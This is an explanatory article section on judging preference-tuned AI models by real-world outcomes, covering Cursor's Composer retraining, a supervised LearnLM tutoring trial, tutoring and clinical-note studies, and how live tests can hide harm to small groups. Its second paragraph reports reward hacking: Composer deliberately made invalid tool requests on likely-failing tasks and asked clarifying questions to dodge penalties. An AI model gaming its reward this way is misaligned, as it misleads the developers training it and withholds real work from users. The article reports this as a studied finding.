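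How people use an answer may be a better signal than whether they say they like it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its Composer model on programmers' reactions as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that in a live test the model's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also responded 10.3% faster, which could explain some of the improvement, since adding a one-second delay on Chai had shortened conversations by 3%. Cursor's account gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

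Composer also learned to exploit this signal. The developers originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader, so it learned to avoid penalties by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The developers corrected both problems by changing how they calculated the reward.

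### Trials that measured learning

Whether a student can solve the next problem without help is a more direct test of benefit. Google and the education company Eedi measured this in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. The tutor was LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model tuned for teaching.

According to *LearnLM* (2024), raters rather than pupils judged how well the model's answers followed instructions about teaching, such as not giving away the solution. Google trained a reward model on these judgements and used it in RLHF. In an earlier evaluation, educators played learners and other experts compared the conversations. The experts preferred LearnLM to the Gemini model it was based on, but this comparison didn't show whether real pupils would learn more.

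In the school trial, pupils who got a maths question wrong received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. Each chat was randomly assigned to a human tutor or to LearnLM. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message before the pupil saw it.

| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake at the next attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered any follow-up question correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
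| Answered the first question on the next topic correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the most informative because pupils had no help with the new topic. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so it probably did at least as well but may not have done better. Its lead over written hints was much more certain.

The supervising tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's messages unchanged or with only one or two characters changed. They most often edited messages to adjust the pace. LearnLM often continued with probing questions after a pupil had found the answer and wanted to move on. It was prompted to teach through questions, so preference tuning may not be responsible. But experts who judge transcripts could easily miss this problem, since they value the extra questions and don't feel the pupil's impatience. The trial can't show how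 pupils would have done with LearnLM without supervision.

The study also had no group that used the original Gemini model, so the benefit could have come from Gemini's general ability, the prompt, the supervision or the tuning for teaching.

Larger studies now measure learning too. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,383 people practising for the GRE, a graduate admissions test. AI tutoring produced learning gains statistically equivalent to those from expert human tutors, and one AI tutor cost about a nine-hundredth as much per percentage point gained. The study did not test whether tuning on a particular group's preferences helped that group. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used exam scores to evaluate a tutor for a school programming course, but the personalisation was in the difficulty of practice questions.

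*Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) used DPO to improve a small model's nursing notes about patients with heart failure. Experts' ratings for qualities such as accuracy and completeness rose by 14 to 20 points, but were still 18 to 20 points below those for notes written by people. The study did not measure whether the notes improved patients' care.

### What a live test can isolate

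Live tests assign users to models at random, so differences between the groups come from the model they received and not from who chose to use it. These tests also involve people pursuing their own goals, and can be large enough to detect small effects. But they measure only the combined effect of everything that differs between the two versions.

| Trial | Source of the training signal | Comparison | What the comparison isolates |
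|---|---|---|---|
| Irvine and colleagues | Chai users' behaviour | Same chatbot, no reward model | Choosing replies with a reward model |
| Jiang and colleagues | Facebook users' clicks | Model that imitates example rewrites | Reward model and PPO together |
| Nie and colleagues | Mostly trained annotators | Previous version | The whole update |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Raters of teaching quality | Human tutors or written hints | Supervised LearnLM as a whole |

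Only the Chai trials isolate the effect of the reward model, and even they don't show whether a reward model trained on other people's behaviour would have worked as well. Faults with other causes are also easy to blame on the reward model. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, yet the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during tuning, because the model being tuned was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

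A successful live test can also conceal harm to a small group. Suppose 1% of an app's users are blind, and 30% of both blind and sighted users normally return after a month. A new model raises this to 31% for sighted users but lowers it to 24% for blind users. The overall rate rises to 30.9%, so the update looks like an improvement. With 10,000 people in each arm, about 100 would be blind, and the standard error for the change in their return rate would be about six percentage points, as large as the drop. A bigger test could detect the harm, but only if the company knew which users were blind and analysed their results separately. Even then, retention wouldn't reveal the harm if blind users kept returning because they depended on the app, even though its answers had become less useful to them.
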